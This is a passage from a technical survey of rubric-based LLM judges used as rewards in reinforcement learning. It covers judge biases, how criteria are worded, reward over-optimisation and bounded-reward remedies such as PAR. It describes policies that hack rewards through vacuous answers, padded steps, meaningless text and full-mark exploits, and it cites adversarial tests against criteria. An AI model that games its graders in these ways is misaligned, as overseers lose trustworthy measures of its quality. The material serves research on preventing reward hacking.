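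Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without seeing the answer or the conversation. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both verdicts, was about 0.80 for Gemma's answers and 0.82 for LLaMA's, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Longer criteria and those with words such as "not" and "fail" received negative verdicts more often. Part of this need not be bias, because some requirements are harder to meet and their wording may reflect that. The experiments with altered criteria and answers were meant to rule out this explanation.

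The judge in all of these tests has seven billion parameters and is far weaker than large commercial models. The paper says that limited capacity does not explain its findings, but results from a single small judge can't establish that. The flip rates are not estimates for a frontier model.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) offers some evidence on better judges from a test that changes the answer and keeps the criterion. The test used 1,000 answers that a policy had written during training and the judge had accepted on some criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer, one without the content the criterion required and one without the general remarks. With only the required content removed, GPT-4o-mini still accepted 82.0% of the answers and the newer GPT-5.4-mini accepted 69.8%. With only the general remarks removed, they accepted 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively.

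The newer judge reacted more strongly to the missing content but still passed most of the edited answers. Fan and Yoon call credit given to such answers *vacuous credit*. A better model evidently reduces the problem, but the test gives no reason to assume that it disappears. Both judges are small models within their families, and neither was tested with reversed criteria.

### What happens in training

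*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on models that train on their own judgements, includes an early comparison of two judge prompts. One prompt had the judge choose among five described levels of quality, while the other had it add up points for separate qualities. The judge agreed with human rankings much more often when using the second prompt. This result shows that the choice of prompt can matter a great deal, but it does not isolate the effect of phrasing, because the prompts also differed in the structure of the scale.

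Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, compared rubrics by the policies that they produced. The task was to review a scientific paper by identifying a weakness and then suggesting a revision. The policy, a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters, first learned from examples derived from real reviews and the replies of the papers' authors. GRPO then continued the training with one of three rewards:

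- GPT-5.4 scored each review without a rubric.
- GPT-5.4 applied one fixed rubric to every paper.
- GPT-5.4 applied a rubric written for the particular paper and weakness.

GPT-5.4 wrote the third kind of rubric from two reference reviews, one of them by a person, and sample outputs that showed the policy's common mistakes. The table gives the scores GPT-5.4 gave the resulting policies on a separate test set.

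| Reward | Weakness: technical accuracy | Weakness: overall | Suggestion: usefulness for revision | Suggestion: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Rubric for the case | **68.5** | **69.3** | **77.6** | **73.4** |

The fixed rubric did worse than no rubric on all four measures, and on three of them it left the policy below its starting point. A rubric that has to fit every paper can only contain general criteria, such as being specific, so it can't include the experiment that a particular paper is missing. Without a rubric, GPT-5.4 could use anything it found in the paper.

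Ma and colleagues started each GRPO run from the same fine-tuned model and varied the content of the reward, so their comparison does not test two phrasings of the same requirement. The case-specific rubric also gave the judge information from reference reviews that the other two rewards lacked, which may account for much of its lead. GPT-5.4 wrote these rubrics, supplied the rewards and graded the results, so the scores are open to the same doubt as the gain in the Autorubric run. People compared the final policy with other systems and largely confirmed GPT-5.4's ranking, but they did not grade the policies trained on the alternative rewards.

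A rubric can also make a judge less accurate when no training is involved. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% with a rubric that GPT-4o had written from the prompt alone. When the rubric's author could also see eight sample answers, accuracy rose to 66.8%. The open model Llama-3.1-405B fell from 57.4% to 41.5% with the first kind of rubric and rose to 56.0% with the second, still slightly below its accuracy without a rubric. As in the peer-review study, the rubrics differed in content.

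MetaRubric comes closer to varying the wording alone. Fan and Yoon's method divides training into stages. At the end of each stage, a language model reads the policy's recent answers and proposes a clearer version of an ambiguous criterion. The new version takes effect only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review confirms that the requirement is unchanged. A later section covers methods that instead write new requirements during training.

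The leading example is a patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The policy answers that guidelines differ between regions, without asking where the patient lives. A judge can plausibly accept this answer if the criterion is "considers the patient's location", but the answer clearly fails if the criterion is "asks for the patient's location".

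A single undeserved award like this can reverse an update. Suppose four answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the first got 0.2 of its score from a criterion it did not meet. The group mean is 0.5, so the first answer has a positive advantage and training reinforces it. Without the award, it scores 0.4 against a mean of 0.45, and training makes it less likely.

Fan and Yoon saw signs of the cumulative effect when they trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with fixed rubrics. With either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed.

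The complete MetaRubric method did better than ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge in every reported comparison. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, rose from 8.8 before training to 10.6 with ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with MetaRubric. But the method changes much more than the wording. The judge also rates whether the required content is present and supported, and the lowest of its ratings becomes the criterion's score. Requirements that the policy keeps missing gain weight. Half of the prompts are variants with one altered fact, and a second model adds to the reward by answering questions from the policy's text.

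Other results make it hard to credit the clearer wording with the gain:

- When Fan and Yoon kept everything else but froze the criteria and weights, the score fell by 3.2 points, to about 9.9. That is below ordinary GRPO, which has none of the extra machinery.
- When they trained a fresh policy on the final, revised rubric, it reached only 9.0.
- Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm used with no changes to the rubric, reached 13.3, slightly more than MetaRubric.

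Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they keep up with the policy's changing errors, so a rubric suited to the end of training is less useful at the start. They may be right, but with only one run per setting, differences of one or two points could also be due to chance. The runs also don't compare two phrasings of the same rubric with all else equal.

### Writing a criterion that a judge can check

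Even without a clean training experiment, the failures above show what to avoid in a criterion. This table uses the earlier bicarbonate question, for which Answer A recommended the full 780 mEq within four hours and Answer B recommended about 150 mEq. The first criterion is deliberately vague, and the other two are possible replacements. The dose range is invented for the example, and a clinician would have to set the real one.

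| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives safe and well-explained dosing advice. | Unclear | Unclear |
| Recommends a total of 100 to 200 mEq over the first four hours. Not met if the answer gives no total or recommends a dose outside this range. | Not met | Met |
| Names a specific harm that rapid full correction can cause. Not met by general advice to be careful or to monitor the patient. | Not met | Met if it names the harm |

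A vague rubric item can make two claims at once, for example that the advice is safe and that the answer explains it well. If an answer explains its calculation clearly but recommends a dangerous dose, the judge has to decide whether meeting one claim is enough, and it may decide differently for the next answer. Giving each claim its own item removes that decision. The rubric's writer must then divide the original weight between the two items, because giving each the full weight would double their combined weight.

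If a rubric uses the word "safe", the score depends on what the judge knows about medicine. Even the dataset's own wording, "about 150 mEq", doesn't specify whether 200 would count. An explicit range removes this ambiguity, but it also makes mistakes in the rubric matter more. If the range is too narrow, the judge will consistently reject good answers.

The stated failure condition is meant to keep the judge from giving credit to empty answers. An answer that advises doctors to "correct the acidosis cautiously" sounds relevant to the third criterion but names no harm, so the judge should fail it under that condition. Such conditions usually contain words like "not", which were associated with more negative verdicts in Bagaria and colleagues' data. That correlation doesn't show whether the words themselves made the judge stricter, so after adding a condition, a developer should check that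 good answers still pass.

Roy and colleagues use a similar set of tests for individual criteria. A criterion should measure one behaviour, and its scoring conditions should not contradict each other. A judge should be able to decide it from the prompt, the answer and any material supplied with them. The criterion should also give concrete conditions for high and low scores and make clear which cases it applies to. Their example of a failing rubric asks for replies to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge using it may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a customer 60 days to return a product when the shop's policy allows 30. If the judge were given the policy and asked whether the reply states the correct number of days, it could compare the two instead of relying on a general impression.

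The researchers also measured how much rewriting the criteria helps. For each criterion, one model wrote answers intended to score highly while defeating the criterion's purpose, and another model, which did not see the scores, checked which answers did defeat it. The share of attempts that succeeded fell modestly, from 46.4% to 36.0%, after the researchers revised the criteria, for example by replacing abstract terms with observable ones and stating what the judge should not reward. Agreement between judges hardly changed.

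Shen and colleagues provide some support for splitting broad criteria. Their system split any criterion met by more than two of eight sample answers into finer ones, and discarded duplicates and any criterion that favoured answers from a weaker model. With the remaining criteria weighted equally, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 70.0%, compared with 66.8% with the simpler rubrics written from sample answers. The difference is about 11 of the 350 pairs in the test, and some of it may be due to the filtering.

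A precise criterion can still reward the wrong thing, since an answer can name a harm of rapid correction and be poor in every other respect. A later section covers the weaknesses of criteria that a policy can meet just by including something. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that small rubric edits can pass benchmark validation and still shift a judge's preferences and the behaviour of models trained on its verdicts. Before using a revised criterion in training, a developer can grade a sample of the policy's own answers with the old and new wording and read the cases in which the verdict changed. For the most heavily weighted criteria, the developer can also write one answer that meets the criterion and one that just misses it, then check whether the judge passes only the first.

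## Why a bounded reward limits over-optimisation

Careful rubric wording reduces a judge's mistakes but doesn't eliminate them, so the outcome of a training run also depends on how much extra reward the model being trained can get from the remaining mistakes. A fixed score range limits that amount. The case for such a limit rests on both mathematics and experiments, but nearly all the experiments used learned reward models rather than rubric judges.

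### The over-optimisation curve

Detecting a fall in true quality during training requires measuring it throughout the run, and human ratings would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the score from a six-billion-parameter OpenAI reward model, the "gold" score, as the truth. They used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which predates GRPO and trains a critic.

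The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma\log d)$$

where α and γ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\gamma-1}$, so a smaller γ means a later and higher peak. One value of α fitted proxies of every size, and only γ changed. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, as did proxies trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance.

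The researchers also tried sampling *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, which requires no training. The curve for this method had a slightly different form, $d(\alpha-\gamma d)$. They chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with six billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the stronger policy did not over-optimise sooner. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, halting the policy at some point on the curve without changing the curve itself. They warn that the KL result may depend on their training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

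*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It fitted the same formula to them, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Models can also over-optimise rubric rewards, as happened in the HealthBench runs with fixed rubrics.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how good the proxy is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and derived a rule for the attainable gain in true reward. It grows roughly as

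$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further divergence gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. So it matters a good deal what determines how much divergence a policy spends, and the range of the reward is one of the things that do.

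### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective from the first section is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The best policy for this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

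The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that this policy is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π is π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

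Now suppose that every reward lies between *a* and *b*. *Z* is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, so it lies between $e^{a/\beta}$ and $e^{b/\beta}$. For any answer, therefore,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}\le e^{(b-a)/\beta}$$

The KL divergence of π* from the reference model is the average logarithm of this ratio over answers drawn from π*, so it cannot exceed $(b-a)/\beta$. With a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence cannot exceed 10, and no answer can become more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under the reference model.

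Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in a million answers, ordinary answers score 0.5, the exploit scores 1, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the exploit's odds against an ordinary answer by $e^{(1-0.5)/0.1}=e^5$, or about 148, so the exploit still appears only about once in 6,700 answers. If the same judge scored from 0 to 10, with ordinary answers at 5 and the exploit at 10, the factor would be $e^{50}$ and virtually every answer would contain the exploit.

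| Reward range | Ordinary answer | Exploit | β | Factor on the odds | Exploit's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | 17 million | 95% |
| 0 to 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 × 10²¹ | nearly 100% |
| 0 to 10 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 148 | 0.015% |

The first and last rows agree because the formula contains only the ratio of reward to β. Rescaling a reward from 0–10 to 0–1 therefore has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by ten. A fixed range is still useful because a developer can work out in advance what a given β will permit, but the bound means little unless β is also stated.

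Without a KL penalty, bounding the reward does not change the optimal policy, which puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers whether they score 1 or 1,000. A real run stops before reaching that policy, and the bound's effect during training depends on the algorithm. GRPO, for example, divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any fixed rescaling, so a calculation that depends on the reward's scale does not carry over to it directly.

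*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) includes a small experiment on the trade-off between the bound and β. A reward model steered the language model's choice of each token with strength 1/β, while the language model's parameters stayed fixed. Without a bound, there was no sign of reward hacking at a strength of 0.5. At higher strengths, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the comparison answers fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 2 prevented this hacking.

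### Where the cap can leak

The cap applies to the distance from one reference model. Some training runs periodically replace the reference with the current policy, and each replacement allows another factor of up to $e^{(b-a)/\beta}$. In the example, the exploit's share at the optimum would rise from one in a million to 0.015% after the first stage, 2.2% after the second and 77% after the third. The formula permits these increases, but real runs may go better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that such resets led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

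Negative weights also raise the cap on the probability ratio. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) divides the points a response earns by the total of the rubric's positive points and uses the result unchanged, so the earlier weights of 5 and −1 would give a range from −0.2 to 1. At β = 0.1, this raises the cap from $e^{10}$ to $e^{12}$, more than seven times as high.

Even when each step's reward is bounded, longer tasks leave more room for over-optimisation because the policy can raise its total by adding steps. If a judge gives each step a reward between 0 and 1, fifty steps can earn 50. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports this problem with reward models that score each step of a solution, where policies gained reward by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies caps each step's reward at a threshold and then subtracts the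 threshold, so no step can earn more than zero and extra steps cannot raise the total. Another rewards the difference between adjacent steps, so most of the terms cancel in the total. *TRCA* (2026), a method for rubric rewards in long tasks, has a component that rewards each positive rubric item only the first time the policy meets it, so the component's total has the same upper limit however long the task runs.

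### Errors with heavy tails

The formula for π* works only if *Z* is finite, and *Z* can be infinite when the reward is unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly a KL penalty can fail in that case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They write the proxy reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error. Over-optimisation depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as *t* grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but the normal distribution is not.

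Suppose that, under the reference model, the chance of a reward above *t* is $t^{-3}$. A policy can copy the reference model nearly all the time and produce an answer scoring above *t* with probability 10/*t*. Its average reward then rises by at least about 10, whatever *t* is, but the KL cost falls as *t* grows:

- At *t* = 1,000, the policy uses the extreme answers 1% of the time and the divergence is about 0.15.
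- At *t* = 1,000,000, it uses them once in 100,000 answers and the divergence is about 0.0003.

Extreme scores are rare in the reference model, but not so rare that a policy must diverge far from it to produce them more often. If the scores were normally distributed, the same change would require a divergence that grows with *t*, reaching about 5,000 at *t* = 1,000.

Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than that model, because it has hardly changed. Its high average comes from occasional answers with enormous, meaningless scores, which no positive value of β prevents.

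Bounding the reward prevents a policy from greatly raising its average reward by changing only a few answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing 1% of the answers can raise the average by at most 0.01. A large gain therefore requires a large change in behaviour, which incurs a larger KL penalty. In the formula, *Z* is at most $e^{b/\beta}$, where *b* is the upper bound on the reward. The bound has to apply to each answer separately. If a developer passes the *average* reward through a bounded function, a few extreme answers can still push the average to its ceiling with almost no KL penalty, and Kwa and colleagues show that nearly optimal policies then gain almost nothing in true value.

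The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. Scores for 16,000 texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, although scores for random tokens were harder to classify with one of the two models. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, which is too little to justify the divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out sequences that are easier to exploit.

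Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in reward models. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, quality can rise without limit as β, the weight on the KL penalty, falls. But their theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true value, and they suggest that the errors in Gao's reward models depend on quality, so that whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make the answer worse. A bound therefore protects against the failure that heavy-tailed errors can cause, which nobody has clearly seen in these models, but only partly prevents the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

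Bounding a reward has a drawback when true value is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If its reward is profit clipped to a narrow range, it has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. A rubric has the same limitation. In the bicarbonate example, an answer that recommended 780 mEq lost five points for its dose, and would have lost the same number for recommending ten times as much.

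### A ceiling set by a good answer

A reward can have a ceiling without having a floor. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed replacing the reward model's score *r* with

$$u=\log\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of an answer to the same prompt that counts as good enough. The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the probability that the reward model prefers the new answer to the good-enough one. Far below the reference score, *u* rises point for point with *r*. Above it, *u* flattens out and never exceeds 0.

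Suppose the reward model prefers one answer to the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Both answers are clearly good, and a reward model can hardly tell them apart reliably. With the raw scores and β = 1, the optimal policy shifts the odds towards the second answer by a factor of 10. With the transformed scores, the factor is only 1.01, so the policy has more to gain from improving its weak answers than from improving those that already score well.

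Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward produced better policies than the raw reward, according to two evaluators not used in training. Policies trained on the transformed reward also formatted answers as lists and told users to consult a professional less often, both of which are easy ways to raise the reward.

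Their ablation helps show what a ceiling contributes. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected from the formula for π*, where a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels out. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score gave worse results than the raw reward, even though it imposes the same ceiling of 0.

How much a ceiling restrains a policy depends largely on how close ordinary answers already come to it. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so without centring, ordinary answers to one prompt may all score far below zero, where the transformed reward is still a straight line and does not restrain the policy. On another prompt they may all score far above zero, where the transformed reward is flat and the policy learns little. In the helpfulness runs, Wang and colleagues set the reference at about the 85th percentile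 of the starting model's answers. Roughly 15% of those answers then score at least log 0.5, which puts a lower bound on *Z*, so with β = 1 no answer can become more than about 13 times as likely as it was under the starting model.

### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested bounded rewards more thoroughly. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on a learned reward model. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), leaves out the logarithm and averages over *M* reference answers sampled from the starting model:

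$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\bigl(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(m)}\bigr)$$

The resulting reward lies between 0 and 1 and is the average probability that the reward model prefers the new answer to a reference answer. An answer that scores the same as its reference gets 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, a lead of five gives 0.993 and a lead of ten gives 0.99995. So the first point adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from five points to ten adds less than 0.007. The policy starts out scoring the same as the references, where the reward rises fastest, and each further point adds less.

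The main experiments used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, on about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. DeepSeek-V3 judged the policy's answers against the starting model's, which gave a win rate to compare with the proxy reward.

With the raw reward, the proxy score rose while the win rate fell sharply. One policy, asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, wrote technical and celestial terms that meant almost nothing. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, praised the Caribbean at length but gave no prices.

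Fu and colleagues then restrained the raw reward in two ways. In some runs they raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, and in others they capped every score at a ceiling, such as 5. Both changes lowered the proxy score and raised the win rate, and lower ceilings helped more. The ceiling runs are the most direct evidence that a bound matters, because they change nothing else. We would expect a larger KL penalty to have a similar effect if the range matters only relative to β, but this result is hard to square with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty merely stops the policy earlier.

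The researchers also compared PAR with other remedies, some of which change the reward model and some only its output. The table gives results after one pass through the training data. The win rate is against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, and is adjusted for answer length. A win rate of 50 means no improvement. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

| Method | What it does | Limits on the reward | Win rate (%) | Average length | MT-Bench |
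|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | Uses the score unchanged | None | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| ODIN | Separates quality from length | None | 0.0 | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Reg | Regularises the reward model | None | 0.0 | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| WARM | Averages several reward models' weights | None | 60.7 | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Meanstd | Standardises by running mean and deviation | None | 0.03 | 3,183 | 1.51 |
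| Clip | Cuts off scores beyond one running deviation from the running mean | Moving | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Minmax | Rescales by running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | Wang and colleagues' transformation | Above only | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | Centred sigmoid | 0 to 1 | **70.8** | 1,207 | **5.06** |

The two methods that confine the reward to 0–1 performed best. But WARM also did well without a bound, by making the reward model more reliable, so bounding is one remedy among several. In a second pass of training, the win rates of Minmax and WARM fell, while PAR's held up.

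The figures near zero exaggerate what PAR adds to a carefully managed run. They describe policies after a full pass, long after some had collapsed, and a developer who was checking win rates would have stopped earlier. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little for the best checkpoint. PAR helps by making good performance last longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less.

### What the bound explains, and what it doesn't

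The formula for π* accounts for only part of these results. The KL coefficient in the comparison was 0.005, so a reward between 0 and 1 caps the probability ratio at $e^{200}$, which is too high to be a restraint. An exploit that takes an answer from level with its reference to five points ahead could still dominate the policy's outputs. But the sigmoid's flat top greatly reduces the incentive to raise scores that are already high. Going from five points ahead to ten multiplies the odds at the optimum by about 4, compared with $e^{1000}$ under the raw reward.

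Those extra points are also the least useful. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference for an answer tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8 and less closely above that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference.

Their own explanation is that the critic learns to predict rewards by minimising squared errors, so very large rewards produce very large errors, and poor predictions then distort the advantages and the updates. The critic's measured loss was steadier with PAR. They also prove that a bounded reward limits the variance of the quantity the critic has to predict. At their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is one million, so the theorem guarantees very little and the measured loss is much better evidence.

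If the critic is an important part of the story, PAR should matter less under GRPO, which has none. In further runs with four base models and a different dataset, that is roughly what happened. PPO with the raw reward collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and PAR prevented it. Under GRPO, the results were milder:

- With Gemma2-2B, both rewards gave stable training.
- With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy score rose. PAR showed the same divergence but ended near 62%.
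- With Qwen3-4B, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at about 84% against 81%.

These smaller effects are a better guide to rubric training than the larger ones in the PPO table, because rubric training most often uses GRPO. GPT-5-nano judged these runs. Two of the researchers checked 200 of its comparisons from one PPO run by hand and agreed with it about three quarters of the time.

Clip bounds the reward at every step, yet it did as badly as no bound at all. Fu and colleagues don't explain why, but the reason may be that its limits, the running mean plus and minus one running standard deviation, rise with the policy's scores. Suppose scores start around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and exploitation later lifts them to around 20 with the same spread. Clip's range moves from between −2 and 2 to between 18 and 22, so an answer that climbs from 20 to 22 still gains two points. Under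 PAR, with the reference still at 0, the same climb adds about two billionths to the reward.

Moving limits can't be the whole explanation, because Minmax has them too. The difference may be that Minmax always rescales its range to a width of 1. When exploitation pushes the maximum up, each additional point of raw score adds less reward under Minmax, whereas under Clip a one-point increase inside the window always adds one point of reward. If raw scores had ranged from −5 to 25, the increase from 20 to 22 would add 0.07 to the reward under Minmax. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

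A fixed range alone isn't enough to prevent over-optimisation. Fu and colleagues tried a reward bounded between 0 and 1, like PAR's, but shifted the sigmoid to the right, so the reward stayed near 0 until an answer led its reference by several points and then rose steeply towards 1. The policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later. Uncentred sigmoid-like functions also did worse than centred ones, in line with Wang and colleagues' ablation.

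### Rubric judges

A weighted fraction of rubric points already provides some of this protection. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a rubric judge's score as the true reward plus a bias and random noise. If both the score and the true reward lie between 0 and 1, the error must lie between -1 and 1, so the heavy-tailed failure cannot occur. The limits are also fixed, unlike Clip's. But a weighted fraction doesn't flatten near the top. With equal weights, the last criterion adds as much to the score as the first, so the policy has the same incentive to win a doubtful final point as an obvious early one.

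No published experiment appears to vary only the bound while a rubric judge supplies the score. Such a test could compare normalised rubric scores with raw point totals at the same β, using an algorithm that doesn't standardise rewards. Until someone runs it, the benefit of bounding a rubric reward is an inference from mathematics and from results with reward models.

The most closely related evidence shows that a policy can still hack a judge whose scores are bounded. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on mathematical problems with a language model that graded answers from 1 to 5. They used gradient regularisation, which steers updates towards regions where the reward is more accurate, to keep the policy from hacking the judge. The limited range of the grades was evidently not enough by itself. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise reports that language models judging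 school mathematics without examples to guide them are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning.

No choice of range helps when an exploit earns full marks, because the formula then multiplies its probability by the same factor as an excellent answer's. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers are excellent and score 1, 4% contain an exploit that also scores 1, and the rest score 0.5. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives excellent answers 18% of the time and exploits 71% of the time. Exploits are more common because the reference model produced them four times as often, and reducing β to 0.05 raises their share to 80%. If the judge instead caught part of the fault and scored the exploit at 0.8, then at β = 0.1 exploits would drop to 25% of answers and excellent answers would make up 46%.

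## Clipping, saturation and comparison within a group

Rescaling a reward changes the optimal policy under a KL penalty, but GRPO cancels any fixed rescaling before it updates the policy.

### Why the range drops out

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward in a group by a positive constant *a* and adds a constant *b*. The group's mean becomes *aμ* + *b* and its standard deviation becomes *aσ*, so the advantage of answer *i* is

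$$\frac{(a r_i+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

which is what it was before. Dividing ratings from 0 to 10 by ten therefore changes nothing in GRPO's advantages. Nor does dividing rubric points by the total weight, because all the answers in a group share one rubric and so one divisor. (The divisor also cancels in Rubric Dropout, a method from a later section that hides the same random criteria from the whole group.) A developer who uses GRPO therefore cannot tighten the KL bound from the previous section by shrinking the reward's range.

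The cancellation works only for linear changes. A sigmoid or a clip alters the relative distances between the answers' rewards, so it affects the advantages. The small constant that many implementations add to the denominator also prevents the cancellation, but only when the rewards are nearly equal.

Standardising also caps an answer's advantage at $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of *G* answers, however large its reward, which is 2.65 for eight answers and 3.87 for sixteen. This cap may be one reason unbounded rewards did less damage under GRPO than under PPO in Fu and colleagues' runs.

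An answer reaches the limit whenever it alone differs from the rest of its group and scores higher:

| Rewards of eight answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the best | Advantage of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0, one at 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Seven at 0.90, one at 0.95 | 0.906 | 0.017 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Eight at 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

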